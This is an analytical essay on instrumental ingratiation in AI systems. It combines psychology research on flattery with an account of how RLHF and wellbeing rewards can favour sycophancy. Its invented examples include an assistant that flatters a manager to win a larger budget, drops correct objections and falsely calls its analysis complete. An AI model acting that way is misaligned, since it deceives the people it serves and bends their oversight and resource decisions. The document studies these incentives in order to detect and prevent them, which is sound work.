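# Instrumental ingratiation in AI systems rewarded for pleasing or helping people

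## Ingratiation, and how AI systems come to be rewarded for pleasing people

Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make a particular person like the actor, usually so that the person will later give the actor something. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in laboratories and workplaces. It now matters for AI systems too, because companies train them partly on whether people like their answers, and people who like an AI system can give it a bigger budget, more data or wider permissions.

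Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to review a plan for opening a second warehouse. The plan is weak because it bases its sales forecast on one good quarter and leaves out the cost of staff, but the assistant calls it thorough and well judged. A month later the manager approves a larger budget for the assistant, with more computing time and access to the company's sales records.

The assistant may have misread the plan. Or its training may have left it with a habit of praising whatever users show it, in which case it would have praised the same plan from an intern who controls no budget. Or it may have praised the plan because pleased managers increase budgets. The conversation with the manager would read the same in all three cases. Only the third case is *instrumental ingratiation*, which means pleasing someone because being liked brings a further benefit, so that the pleasing would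 stop if the benefit did. *Sycophancy* is the broader term for excessive agreement with or praise of a user, whatever the cause, so it also covers the habit.

### What counts as ingratiation

Modern research on ingratiation starts with the social psychologist Edward E. Jones's 1964 book *Ingratiation*, which defines the term in two ways that don't quite match. The broad definition covers all social behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target", the target being the person the actor wants to please (quoted in Tulips, 1977, *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*). Jones recognised that this was too inclusive, since it covers the everyday wish to be liked. The narrower definition is "strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" in how attractive that person finds the actor's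 qualities (in Hamilton, 1983, *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*).

The word "illicitly" accounts for most of the difference. Tulips uses theories of social exchange to explain it. One theory holds that people who deal with each other share a norm that each side's rewards should match what it puts in. The ingratiator breaks the norm by seeming to put in more than they do, like the student who tells a tutor that other deadlines were pressing when the essay was due. In another theory, a person with little power over a decision brings in something irrelevant to it. Jones's example was an executive who sets out to be amusing company in order to change what the manager will eventually decide. The warehouse case is similar, because the assistant's budget ought to depend on how useful its work is, and the praise changes the decision without changing the usefulness.

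Jones named three tactics: praising the other person, agreeing with them, and presenting oneself favourably. He counted favours as self-presentation, as Ding (2022) notes in *Better the Devil You Know Than the Saint You Don't*. Later work, including *Situational and Dispositional Factors as Antecedents of Ingratiatory Behaviors in Organizational Settings* (Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton, 2004), treats favours as a separate tactic. This suits AI systems better, because many now carry out tasks as well as talk. Most of the workplace examples below come from Ding, and the AI examples are invented.

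| Tactic | Among people at work | From an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | A supervisor tells a team member who has taken up exercise that they look fit | It calls a weak business plan thorough |
| Agreement | A supervisor adopts a team member's political views | It drops a correct objection as soon as the user pushes back |
| Favourable self-presentation | A job candidate stresses how hard they are willing to work | It describes its analysis as complete when it skipped half the figures |
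| Favours | An employee does a task that nobody required | It drafts the manager's speech, unasked, the week before a budget review |

A favour works partly through debt. As Kacmar and colleagues explain, the norm of reciprocity leaves the target owing something in return.

People can ingratiate themselves by presenting themselves modestly. Tulips describes a 1963 experiment in a naval training programme, in which Jones and two colleagues told low-ranking trainees to ingratiate themselves with someone of higher rank. The trainees described themselves less favourably than a control group did on the qualities they thought important. The researchers interpreted this modesty as implied praise, because it made the superior look better by comparison. A chatbot does the same when it tells a manager "you understand this business far better than I could", and a reviewer who only counts compliments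 could easily miss it.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI sycophancy as mostly reactive. The system endorses a view after the user states it, whereas a skilled human flatterer steers the conversation towards a chance to flatter. This is a fair description of chatbots, but it is less accurate for an assistant that works unsupervised for hours and decides which messages to send and which extra tasks to take on.

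### The same act, with and without a motive

None of these tactics is suspicious in itself. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* lists asking questions, paying attention, smiling, helping and showing loyalty, all of which good friends also do. Vonk counts an act as ingratiation when the actor does it in order to be liked. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if you do it because you want to borrow their car later, but otherwise it is just helpful. So a list of phrases or behaviours is not enough to identify ingratiation, in people or in software.

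Vonk adds that people often ingratiate without being aware of it, so the motive need not be conscious. This makes the concept easier to apply to AI systems. Whether such systems can have motives at all is disputed (Du and colleagues hold that they lack intentions and conscious goals), but one can still ask whether their pleasing behavior depends on the benefit it brings.

Researchers have begun to turn Jones's theory into measurements. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) varies the emotional setting of a conversation and compares a model's independent evaluation with the response it gives to the user. This comparison follows from the theory, since flattery often works only if the flatterer hides that the opinion was made to fit the listener. A gap between the two evaluations is good evidence that the model fitted its answer to the person, but much weaker evidence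 about why. An assistant that flatters everyone and one that flatters only budget-holders would both show a gap when the user is a manager with a budget.

### When ingratiation is worth it

Jones also asked what makes a person ingratiate, and answered with three determinants. Tulips sets them out under Jones's headings:

1. *Incentive.* How much does the actor want the benefit, is the target the only source of it, and how much harm could the target do if the attempt goes wrong?
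2. *Subjective probability of success.* How likely does the actor think it is that the target will value the gesture, and respond with the benefit the actor wants?
3. *Perceived legitimacy.* Does the act feel justified? Tulips's example is a captured explorer who flatters a chief to escape death and is unlikely to agonise afterwards about sincerity.

A 1973 book by Jones and Camille Wortman has five factors, which Fisher (1982) lists in *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities*. It splits the 1964 scheme's incentive factor into three: the nature of the reward, its size relative to the risks, and the uniqueness of the target. The other two factors, chance of success and legitimacy, are unchanged. Jones and Wortman also treat dependence as a necessary condition, meaning that the actor has no reason to ingratiate unless the target controls something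 the actor needs.

The scheme is close to an ordinary calculation of expected value. Let *y* be the value of the benefit, *z* the harm if the target sees through the attempt, *q* the chance of success, and *c* the discomfort of doing something that feels wrong. Ingratiation is then worthwhile when

*qy* − (1 − *q*)*z* − *c* > 0.

Tulips argues on these grounds that Jones didn't need legitimacy as a separate factor, because moral discomfort is one more cost to subtract from the benefit. That seems right as arithmetic. But when the actor is an AI system, keeping legitimacy separate is useful for preventing ingratiation, because a company influences each factor differently. It changes *y* by changing what the system can gain, *q* by changing who makes the decision and what they know, and *c*, if at all, through what training and instructions present as acceptable.

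The experiments give the scheme some support. In a 1969 study that Tulips reports, people hoping for a well-paid position described themselves more modestly when they thought the interviewer knew the choice was his than when they thought he believed a coin toss would decide it. An interviewer who knows his own power is more likely to be suspicious, so ingratiation is less likely to succeed and people turn to subtler methods. Hamilton reports that superiors with discretion over rewards attracted more ingratiation, though confounds make that finding less certain. Hamilton also reports that people ingratiated more when they were bad at the task or could not tell how the superior would judge it.

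There is little evidence on how the size of a reward affects ingratiation. Hamilton complained in 1983 that nobody had run an experiment that varied how attractive the reward was. Participants had played for one to three dollars, or for a little course credit. They ingratiated even for these small rewards, which suggests that the tendency is easy to trigger, but the experiments don't show how it grows with larger rewards.

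### How training rewards pleasing people

Most AI assistants are language models, and developers build them in stages. First they train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result can continue almost any text, but it isn't yet a reliable assistant. To make it one, developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks which is better.
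2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. It gives every answer a score.
3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The score in the last step is the *reward signal*, the number that training pushes the system to increase. People don't check most of the answers in this step, so the raters' tastes, good or bad, shape the system through the reward model.

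Training can greatly amplify a small bias in raters' preferences. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The usual formula for the reward model sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + *e*^(*s*B − *s*A)), where *s*A and *s*B are the scores. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.41 higher. If the penalty has weight *β*, the best solution for the language model multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by *e*^(0.41/*β*). With *β* at 0.1, a plausible setting, that factor is about 58. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 98% of the time after it, though nobody in the example wanted that. Real training does not reach this exact optimum, and real answers differ in many ways at once, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

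*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes 2024 results from Sharma and colleagues, who examined human preference data collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising a model against the learned preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. It is harder to say how much each stage of training contributes to the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier evidence was mostly observational and could not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the algorithm that optimises it. The paper aims to trace how human comparisons lead to a biased reward, and how that reward leads to a model that agrees more.

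This happens because developers train on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. They want good advice, but they collect raters' opinions of the advice. The method works because good advice usually gets good ratings, but training rewards anything that improves the rating. A model can earn a good rating by finding the flaw in the warehouse plan or by praising the plan, and praise is much easier when the flaw is hard to find or the rater would rather not hear about it. The people in the experiments who ingratiated because they were bad at the task were in a similar position, since they couldn't earn a good evaluation by doing the work well.

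### Why a better reward does not settle the matter

A natural response is to reward something closer to what people need. Approval, satisfaction and wellbeing can all serve as a *prosocial reward*, a reward signal meant to represent what is good for a person, but they create different problems.

When an AI system is rewarded for approval, pleasing people earns reward directly. If the manager's thumbs-up raises the reward, praising the warehouse plan earns it immediately, even if no budget follows. The result is sycophancy, which doesn't require the system to plan ahead.

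An assistant rewarded for people's wellbeing can still get more reward by flattering them, even though the reward isn't directly for praise. Suppose the company uses the assistant to support its employees and rewards it for how well they are doing over the following year. Praise for the warehouse plan may now lower the reward a little, since a manager who opens a failing warehouse will have a bad year. But the manager also decides the assistant's budget, and with a larger one it could support five hundred more people. Suppose praise raises the chance of getting the larger budget by *q*, that budget would add *g* to total wellbeing, and the bad advice would reduce it by *d*. Ignoring the risk that the manager sees through the flattery, the assistant gets more reward by flattering whenever *qg* is greater than *d*, so the more good the larger budget would do, the more harmful the advice can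 be while still increasing the reward.

A reward *licenses* ingratiation when pleasing people for a later benefit is among the best ways to earn that reward. This requires the reward to count what happens after the benefit arrives. A system whose reward depends only on ratings of single answers earns nothing from a budget granted a month later. The benefit must also help the system earn more reward, and the person who grants it must be open to flattery. Finally, honest work must not be an equally good way to win the benefit. If the manager gives budgets only to assistants that find flaws in plans, a wellbeing reward favours finding flaws.

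License is a property of the reward and the setting together. A developer can use it to identify a strategy that training could favour, but not to conclude that a particular system has learned that strategy. The system might never have encountered it in training, or might have learned honest habits that prevent it.

Wellbeing also affects Jones's third determinant. An assistant that flatters to get a budget for helping five hundred people can justify the flattery more easily than one that flatters for approval, just as a person can feel fine about flattering a donor on behalf of a charity. This reduces *c* in the inequality. It is unclear how far this applies to machines, since a system might need no justification to follow its reward. But many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a human reviewer could easily approve the reason "this budget will help more people."

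## What studies of human flattery found: who is fooled, and what the flatterer gains

Whether ingratiation is worth it depends heavily on *q*, the chance that it works. Psychologists have studied for decades how well flattery works between people, who sees through it and what flatterers gain, and a few of their experiments used computers as the flatterer. They have not measured *q* for AI systems seeking larger budgets.

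### How well flattery works

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled earlier studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. A manager can grow fond of a flattering employee without thinking much better of the employee's work. If the same holds for software, flattery should raise users' ratings of how much they like a response more than their ratings of its correctness.

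The forum post *Political Skills which Increase Income* lists Gordon's results from 69 studies by tactic. The results are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At a *d* of 0.31, the average score in the flattered group is higher than about 62% of the scores in the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

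| Tactic | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Praise | 0.31 |
| Agreement | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation, all forms together | 0.15 |
| Self-presentation: modesty | 0.77 |
| Self-presentation: apology for poor performance | 0.59 |
| Self-presentation: self-promotion | −0.17 |
| Favours | 0.05 |

Of the main tactics, praise worked best whether people aimed it at superiors, equals or subordinates, and its lead was largest with superiors. Modesty worked even better, which fits the behaviour of the naval trainees who played down their own qualities in front of someone senior. Apology also worked well, so a chatbot that apologises at length for a mistake may gain more goodwill than one that simply corrects it. But the 69 studies covered so many tactics that there can't be many studies of each, so the figures for individual tactics are rough.

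Flatterers also did much better in laboratory studies than in real workplaces, where the average effect was negative. One reader of the post suggested that flattery works only on strangers, and that long-standing colleagues learn to recognise it. The post's author replied that the setting stops mattering in Gordon's data once the analysis accounts for *transparency*, meaning how obvious the ingratiation is. Flattery that the target notices works less well, though it still has some effect. This is a bad sign for training on human ratings, which will tend to favour forms of flattery that raters fail to notice.

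The post also cites a more encouraging review, by Higgins and colleagues, of 23 studies of influence tactics and career success. Ingratiation had a correlation of 0.23 with success, and making a logical case from data had a correlation of 0.26. A reward gives someone reason to ingratiate only if honest work would not win the benefit equally well, and in these workplaces reasoned argument did about as well. These are only correlations, though, and we can learn little from them about people who have no good case to make but can still flatter.

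### Why targets believe praise that observers doubt

Gordon found that ingratiation affects its targets differently from observers. According to *Ingratiation*, observers usually notice it quickly, while targets are less suspicious and tend to like the ingratiator. Vonk (2002), in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, argues that the difference arises because people want to believe good things about themselves. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, draw on that paper and add that praise fits the favourable view most people already have of themselves, so they rarely look closely at the flatterer's motives. Observers don't get the same pleasure from the praise and are more likely to see it as strategic.

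In an experiment that Medical Economics describes, 55 students read a very flattering piece of direct mail from a shop. The motive was obvious, and the researchers expected the students to discount the praise, but the students rated the shop higher, both when they had little time to think and when they were asked again a few days later. The effect was stronger in students who engaged in self-criticism and weaker in those who practised self-affirmation, as one would expect if people accept praise because it makes them feel better. If users respond to an AI system's flattery in the same way, asking them to slow down before rating an answer probably wouldn't be enough to prevent inflated ratings. The sample was small, though, and the students had nothing to lose by thinking well of a shop.

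### The ingratiator's dilemma

Jones called one limit on flattery the *ingratiator's dilemma*. The more someone needs another person's goodwill, the more reason they have to flatter, but that need also makes their praise more suspect.

Ingratiation is worthwhile when *qy* − (1 − *q*)*z* − *c* > 0, and the dilemma means that the chance of success, *q*, falls as the benefit, *y*, rises. Suppose the harm from discovery, *z*, is 2 and the discomfort, *c*, is 1. A benefit of 5 with a 60% chance of success gives the flatterer a net gain of 1.2. If the benefit doubles to 10, but the target now knows how much the flatterer wants it and the chance of success halves to 30%, the net gain falls to 0.6.

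Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018), in *Poisoned Praise*, tested whether powerful people are more suspicious of praise. They told students they would work with a partner, who did not exist, and made each student a boss, a subordinate or an equal. Bosses controlled raffle money and bonus course credits, and expected to evaluate the partner. The students wrote about how their personality resembled a cheetah's, an elephant's or a monkey's, then received praise for their writing that supposedly came from the partner. The students then rated possible reasons for the praise, some about the partner ("S/he wants me to like her/him") and others about themselves ("My creative ability"). The researchers subtracted the second score from the first to measure how far each student discounted the praise.

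Among the 121 students in the analysis, bosses discounted the praise more than subordinates or equals did. They also attributed significantly more negative traits to the partner than subordinates did, but the difference from equals was only marginally significant. In a second experiment, which compared praise with neutral feedback, powerful participants discounted both. Discounting led them to think worse of the partner only when the feedback was praise.

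This result is compatible with the finding that flattery works best on its targets, because the comparisons are different. Kunstman and colleagues compared powerful targets with less powerful ones, whereas the earlier work compared targets with observers. A boss may well be warier than a subordinate but less wary than a colleague who is only watching. The bosses in the study had also held their power for only a few minutes and had no history with the partner.

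The dilemma may protect people less well against flattery from AI systems, because it works only if the target realises that the flatterer wants something. The manager with the warehouse plan knows that employees want promotions, but might never think that software could have a use for a larger budget. The gain can also go to the operator, the company that deploys the assistant, which the manager doesn't see in the conversation. This is conjecture, but raising the stakes might not make users of AI systems as suspicious as it makes bosses.

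### People respond to praise from computers

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic messages. People who received insincere praise knew it did not depend on what they did, but they still felt better, thought they had done better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly than people who saw generic messages. People who received sincere praise responded in much the same way, although with about fourteen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of praise.

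Fogg and Nass also found, in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They worked longer and did better work, with some evidence of retaliation as well. In Gordon's meta-analysis, favours hardly changed how people judged the person who did them. But favours may still change what people do in return, and if so, a survey of users' opinions would miss much of their effect.

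These computers were far simpler than current chatbots, and people may have become either more wary of machines or more attached to them since 1997. A recent study suggests they are more attached. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Science* that when people asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed their actions 49% more often than human respondents did. In experiments where participants discussed real conflicts from their own lives, a sycophantic model made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. It also made them want to keep using the model, so the flattery gained the model's operator more of their time despite the worse advice.

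### How observers recognise the motive

Most single acts of ingratiation look like ordinary friendliness, so observers need another clue, such as how the same person treats people who have nothing to give. Vonk (1998), in *The slime effect*, reports five experiments about people who are pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. Participants judged such a person extremely dislikeable and "slimy".

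The third experiment looked at how participants reached this judgement. Pleasant behaviour towards a superior made them suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasant behaviour towards subordinates then confirmed the suspicion. Pleasantness towards a superior isn't conclusive by itself, since the person might be pleasant to everyone. Vonk (1999), in *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, found a milder version of the same caution when 129 people rated 20 behaviours. They rated likeable behaviour less extremely when the actor directed it at a superior.

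People readily look for this pattern. In the fifth of the 1998 experiments, participants picked out "licking upward-kicking downward" without prompting, regardless of how much time they had. But in the fourth experiment, participants wrongly came away believing that an actor had been more likeable towards superiors. Someone who reads through an AI assistant's conversations looking for favouritism could make the same mistake, particularly if they know in advance which users control budgets.

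An AI system is also unlikely to be rude to the intern. If it is ingratiating, it will probably tell the intern, but not the manager, about the missing staff costs in the warehouse plan. The intern would then get the less pleasant conversation and the better advice, so counting kind words could mislead an observer.

### What flatterers gain at work

Much of the field evidence on flattery at the top of companies comes from James Westphal, Ithai Stern and their co-authors. In *Mirror, mirror*, an interview by Aubrey Henretty, Stern explains that the work began around the time of the Enron scandal, when people asked why boards had not stopped the misconduct. A common answer was that directors were all alike. Boards then appointed more women and minorities, but directors still didn't really challenge chief executives, so the researchers asked how people become directors. They found little evidence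 that companies choose the people best at supervising the chief executive or giving advice, and ingratiation seemed a better explanation. Westphal and Stern reported in 2006 that flatterers were more likely to receive board appointments, as Rogers and colleagues note in their review.

The appointment benefits the flatterer, but shareholders needed a director who would object to bad decisions. A later study by Park, Westphal and Stern, *Set Up for a Fall*, found that chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement tended to stick with failing strategies. The reverse explanation is difficult to rule out in a field study, since stubborn executives might attract flatterers or drive away everyone else. If the effect is real, one piece of dishonest praise can do more harm than one bad decision, because it also makes the decision harder to reverse. For the assistant rewarded for wellbeing,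 this would increase *d*, the harm that its bad advice does.

More flattery doesn't always bring more gain. Wang, Liden, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Curvilinear Effect of Newcomer Ingratiation on Leader–Member Exchange*, studied the quality of new employees' working relationships with their supervisors. In the first of three field studies, the relationship improved with ingratiation up to a point and then got worse. The researchers' explanation is that a supervisor can believe both that the newcomer wants a good relationship and that the newcomer is out for personal gain. The first belief grows steadily with the amount of ingratiation, while the second is weak when ingratiation is mild but grows faster and faster as it becomes blatant. The second and third studies supported this explanation.

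A toy calculation shows where the peak comes from. Let *x* be the amount of ingratiation, and suppose the supervisor's belief in a friendly motive adds 2*x* to the quality of the relationship while suspicion subtracts *x*². The total, 2*x* − *x*², is highest at *x* = 1 and falls to zero at *x* = 2. If the supervisor is half as suspicious, the total becomes 2*x* − 0.5*x*² and the peak moves to *x* = 2, so more flattery is worthwhile when the supervisor is less suspicious.

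The downward part of the curve offers little reassurance about AI systems. Training that rewards good relationships with users would push a system towards the peak, where people still take the flattery at face value, rather than to the point where they grow tired of it. Wang and colleagues measured ingratiation by supervisors' own ratings of newcomers, which suited their question about supervisors' reactions. But earlier research had found that such ratings correlate only weakly with subordinates' reports of their own ingratiation, so the curve provides little evidence about flattery that supervisors never noticed.

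### Who else pays for it

Rogers and colleagues studied people who watch a leader reward a flatterer. They first surveyed 105 professionals in Singapore, 72 of whom had seen a colleague flatter their leader. Of those 72, 39% had also seen the leader grant the flatterer favours. In these cases, 61% included a pay rise or bonus, and 68% included help with a promotion. These two percentages are based on the memories of only about 28 people, and a disappointed colleague might easily mistake a deserved promotion for a reward for flattery.

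The experiments avoid this problem by controlling what the observers see. In one, 164 people prepared a short presentation and believed they were competing with another participant for a $10 bonus. Each then read a chat in which the competitor told the experimenter "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips. The experimenter gave the tips in half of the chats and refused in the other half. Participants who saw the experimenter help rated the experimenter as more naïve (2.69 against 1.89 on a seven-point scale) and the laboratory as less fair (4.10 against 5.17). They were also less willing to take part in another study with the same experimenter. But they thought the experimenter was warmer, and they did not rate the experimenter as less competent.

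The flattery was the same in both halves of this experiment, so the comparison is between giving and refusing a favour. Some of the reaction may be annoyance that a competitor got help. Even so, the experiment shows an effect on other competitors that a measure of the target's satisfaction would miss. The experimenter and the flatterer could both have been content with the exchange while everyone else in the competition was worse off. Colleagues are in the same position when their projects lose money because a manager gives an ingratiating assistant a larger budget.

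Flattery can also make the flatterer resent the target. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Dark Side of Flattery* describes research by Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, who found this resentment in managers who flatter their chief executive. These managers are then more likely to criticise the chief executive's leadership to journalists. The researchers think that flattering someone threatens the managers' good opinion of themselves, and that they blame the chief executive for this. The finding is a good reason not to treat frequent praise from people as evidence of loyalty, but there is no reason to assume that AI systems work the same way.

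### Some ingratiation is sincere

Ingratiation is usually less sinister than these findings may make it sound. According to *Ingratiation*, it also makes ordinary dealings easier, as when someone says nothing about a colleague's terrible haircut. Jones described a kind of unwitting conspiracy, in which one person wants something, the other enjoys being flattered, and both go away feeling that they get on well. Wang and colleagues treat building a relationship as an inherent part of ingratiation. Keeves and colleagues found less resentment when the manager and the chief executive were friends.

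This view is right about a lot of everyday behaviour, and it is a reason not to train all the warmth out of an AI assistant. The manager with the warehouse plan may find criticism easier to use if the assistant delivers it kindly. But the assistant can be kind and still say that the sales forecast is too optimistic.

Flattery can also be both sincere and instrumental. The Psychologist describes a study by Westphal and Guy Shani of executives who wanted a say in the board membership at another company and had meetings in the six months before the board's nominations meeting. The researchers suspected that successful ingratiators believe what they say, because people readily detect a forced smile or a half-hearted compliment. An executive could therefore prepare by working up some real liking for the other person. The compliments would be sincere, even though the executive would not have made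 them without the prospect of a board seat.

Something similar could happen in an AI system. If training led a model to actually rate a plan more highly because its author controls a budget, the model's independent evaluation would match what it tells the user, and comparing the two would not reveal the bias. Researchers would have to vary who wrote the plan, or what the author could give, and see whether the evaluation changed.

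### Three lessons for AI systems

The first lesson is that the target of flattery should not be the only judge. When the manager clicks a thumbs-up on the assistant's review of the warehouse plan, the company gets a target's opinion, and flattery works best on targets. Someone who didn't write the plan should also rate the review. In the interview with Henretty, Stern similarly tells executives not to take advice only from people who depend on them. Outside judges tend to be cynical about praise and may mark down an assistant for praising a plan that really is good, so they need the sales and staffing figures as well as the conversation.

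A second check is to compare how the system treats people with different amounts of power, keeping the plan the same and changing only whether its author controls a budget. The reviewers should count something, such as how many of the plan's known flaws the assistant mentions, without knowing which author it was addressing. This guards against the mistake Vonk's participants made when they saw favouritism that wasn't there.

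What the target gives away is also evidence of whether flattery worked, because people can honestly report that it had no effect on them and still approve a larger budget, share more data or spend another hour with the assistant. A company can check its records for such decisions and judge whether the assistant's earlier work justified them. If budgets correlate more strongly with the assistant's praise than with the accuracy of its forecasts, the assistant has an incentive to flatter, even if every manager is satisfied with it.

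## Telling instrumental ingratiation from ordinary agreeableness

A company may find that the managers who get the most praise from the assistant also give it the largest budgets. It still doesn't know why the assistant praises them. There are three possible explanations:

- *Pleasing people earns reward directly.* Developers trained the assistant on users' ratings, and praise for the warehouse plan gets a good rating whether or not a budget follows.
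- *Pleasing people happens to bring resources.* The assistant has a habit of praise, perhaps from the text it first learned from. Managers like this and increase its budget, but the budget plays no part in producing the praise.
- *The pleasing persists because it brings resources.* Only this is instrumental ingratiation.

The way to separate these cases is to ask what would make the flattery stop.

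| Why the assistant flatters | If ratings stop counting in training | If the manager stops deciding the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings earn reward | Flattery fades as training continues | Flattery continues |
| Habit, with budgets as a by-product | Flattery continues | Flattery continues |
| Budgets | Flattery continues | Flattery stops |

Flattery that starts as a by-product can become the reason an assistant is kept, without anyone planning it. Suppose a company runs ten versions of its assistant, keeps those whose customers spend more, and drops the rest. If customers spend more on assistants that flatter them, most of the surviving versions will be flatterers after a few rounds. The company's choices make the flattery persist, so no individual version has to respond to money.

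### Whether the system needs a motive

Du and colleagues would rule out instrumental ingratiation in AI systems. They find two defining features of sycophancy in research on people: a slavish manner and an aim that serves the speaker's own interest. They argue that AI systems show only the first, because a system has no self-interest in the usual sense and its agreeable answers come from training data, objectives and design choices. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* They note that dictionaries tie sycophancy to self-interest, while recent AI research mostly treats it as a pattern in a model's outputs, which sets aside the question of motive. They also define it by outputs, since experimenters usually can't observe intent directly.

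That is a good reason not to read a motive into a transcript. But flattery can depend on a budget whether or not the system wants anything. Similarly, a chess program attacks the queen because capturing queens helps to win games, and we can show this without settling what the program wants. If we change the rules so that the capture is worthless and let the program recalculate, it stops attacking the queen.

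The same approach works for training. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. A developer can work this out from the training set-up, without any view about the system's inner life. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained to maximise the sum of its rewards has an incentive to change its users if that makes later rewards easier to get. They also warn that a system may have an incentive and never act on it.

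Du and colleagues describe AI sycophancy as a statistical tendency that applies to all topics and users, without the adjustment to each relationship that human flatterers make. If they are right, an experiment should find that the assistant praises the intern's plan as warmly as the manager's, and that taking the budget decision away from the manager does not change the praise. Their description is probably right for a chatbot trained on ratings of single answers, but it is less safe to assume for an assistant trained on long tasks in which later results count.

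*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that, where a motive is missing, courts could impute an intention to an AI system from its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or the system's foreseeable effects. The last of these is close to negligence. Imputing an intention helps to decide who is responsible, but it doesn't help an engineer find out which of the three explanations is true, because a company could be responsible for foreseeable flattery under any of them.

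### A worked example

Suppose the assistant can either review the warehouse plan candidly or flatter the manager. The numbers below are invented, and benefit and approval each range from 0 to 1.

| | Candid review | Flattering review |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the manager now | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Manager's approval now | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a larger budget | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A larger budget would add 1.5 to the benefit the assistant provides later. This is more than any single review can be worth, because the budget pays for months of work for many people. Which review earns more reward depends on what the developers count and who grants the budget.

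| What training rewards | Candid | Flattering | Better for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval now | 0.6 | 0.8 | Flattery |
| Benefit now | 0.8 | 0.5 | Candour |
| Benefit now and later, manager grants the budget | 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.10 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 | Flattery |
| Benefit now and later, independent grantor | 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.25 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.95 | Candour |

Rewarding an assistant for present benefit instead of approval removes the incentive to flatter, but counting later benefit brings it back, as it did for the assistant rewarded for wellbeing. A developer may still sensibly count later benefit, since good advice often takes months to help. The measurement is sound here, because the reward counts exactly the good the assistant does.

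In the last row, the grantor is a finance committee that never sees the review and grants the larger budget with probability 0.3 whether or not the assistant flatters. The budget is as valuable as before, but flattery no longer makes it more likely, so flattery would only make the assistant's advice worse.

The general rule takes two lines. Let *b*C and *b*F be the present benefit of the candid and flattering reviews, *p*C and *p*F the chances of a larger budget after each, and *V* the later benefit that the budget would add. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the reward gives to later benefit. Flattery earns more when

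*b*F + *γp*F*V* > *b*C + *γp*C*V*,

which rearranges to

*γ*(*p*F − *p*C)*V* > *b*C − *b*F.

Flattery is worthwhile when the discount *γ* times the difference in the chance of the grant times the value of the resource is greater than the benefit lost through bad advice. In the example *γ* is 1, so the left side is 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is greater than the 0.3 on the right. This is the earlier condition *qg* > *d* with a discount added. The manager's approval no longer appears in the rule, and being liked matters only because it raises the chance of a grant.

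With the other numbers unchanged, flattery is no longer worthwhile if the budget is worth less than 1, if the discount is below two thirds, or if flattery raises the chance of a grant by less than 0.2. The last of these is the most useful to know, because if flattery doesn't change the chance of a grant, it can't be worthwhile, however large the budget. The effect of greater capability is less clear, because a better assistant can do more with a budget, which raises *V*, but its candid advice is also worth more, which raises the right side.

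### Finding the incentive in a diagram

We rarely have such numbers for real systems. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a method that needs only a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what affects what. The diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for each thing it is rewarded for, and nodes for other relevant facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. In the assistant's case, one arrow runs from the review to the manager's present benefit. A longer path runs from the review through the manager's goodwill and the budget to later benefit.

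The method looks for an *instrumental control incentive*. There is one on the budget if the assistant's expected reward would change when its influence on the budget changed and everything else about its decision stayed the same. Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision *d* makes

E[*U*(*X*d) | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*].

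Here *U* is the total reward, *o* is what the system has observed, *X*d is the value that *X* would have taken under *d*, and both expectations assume that the system follows π*.

In the example with the manager as grantor, the optimal policy is to flatter, for a reward of 1.25. If the review stays flattering but the chance of the budget being granted is what it would have been after a candid review, the reward falls to 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.80. The rewards differ, so there is an incentive on the budget, and the difference of 0.45 is the left side of the inequality. With the committee as grantor, the same substitution doesn't change the reward, because the chance is 0.3 after either review.

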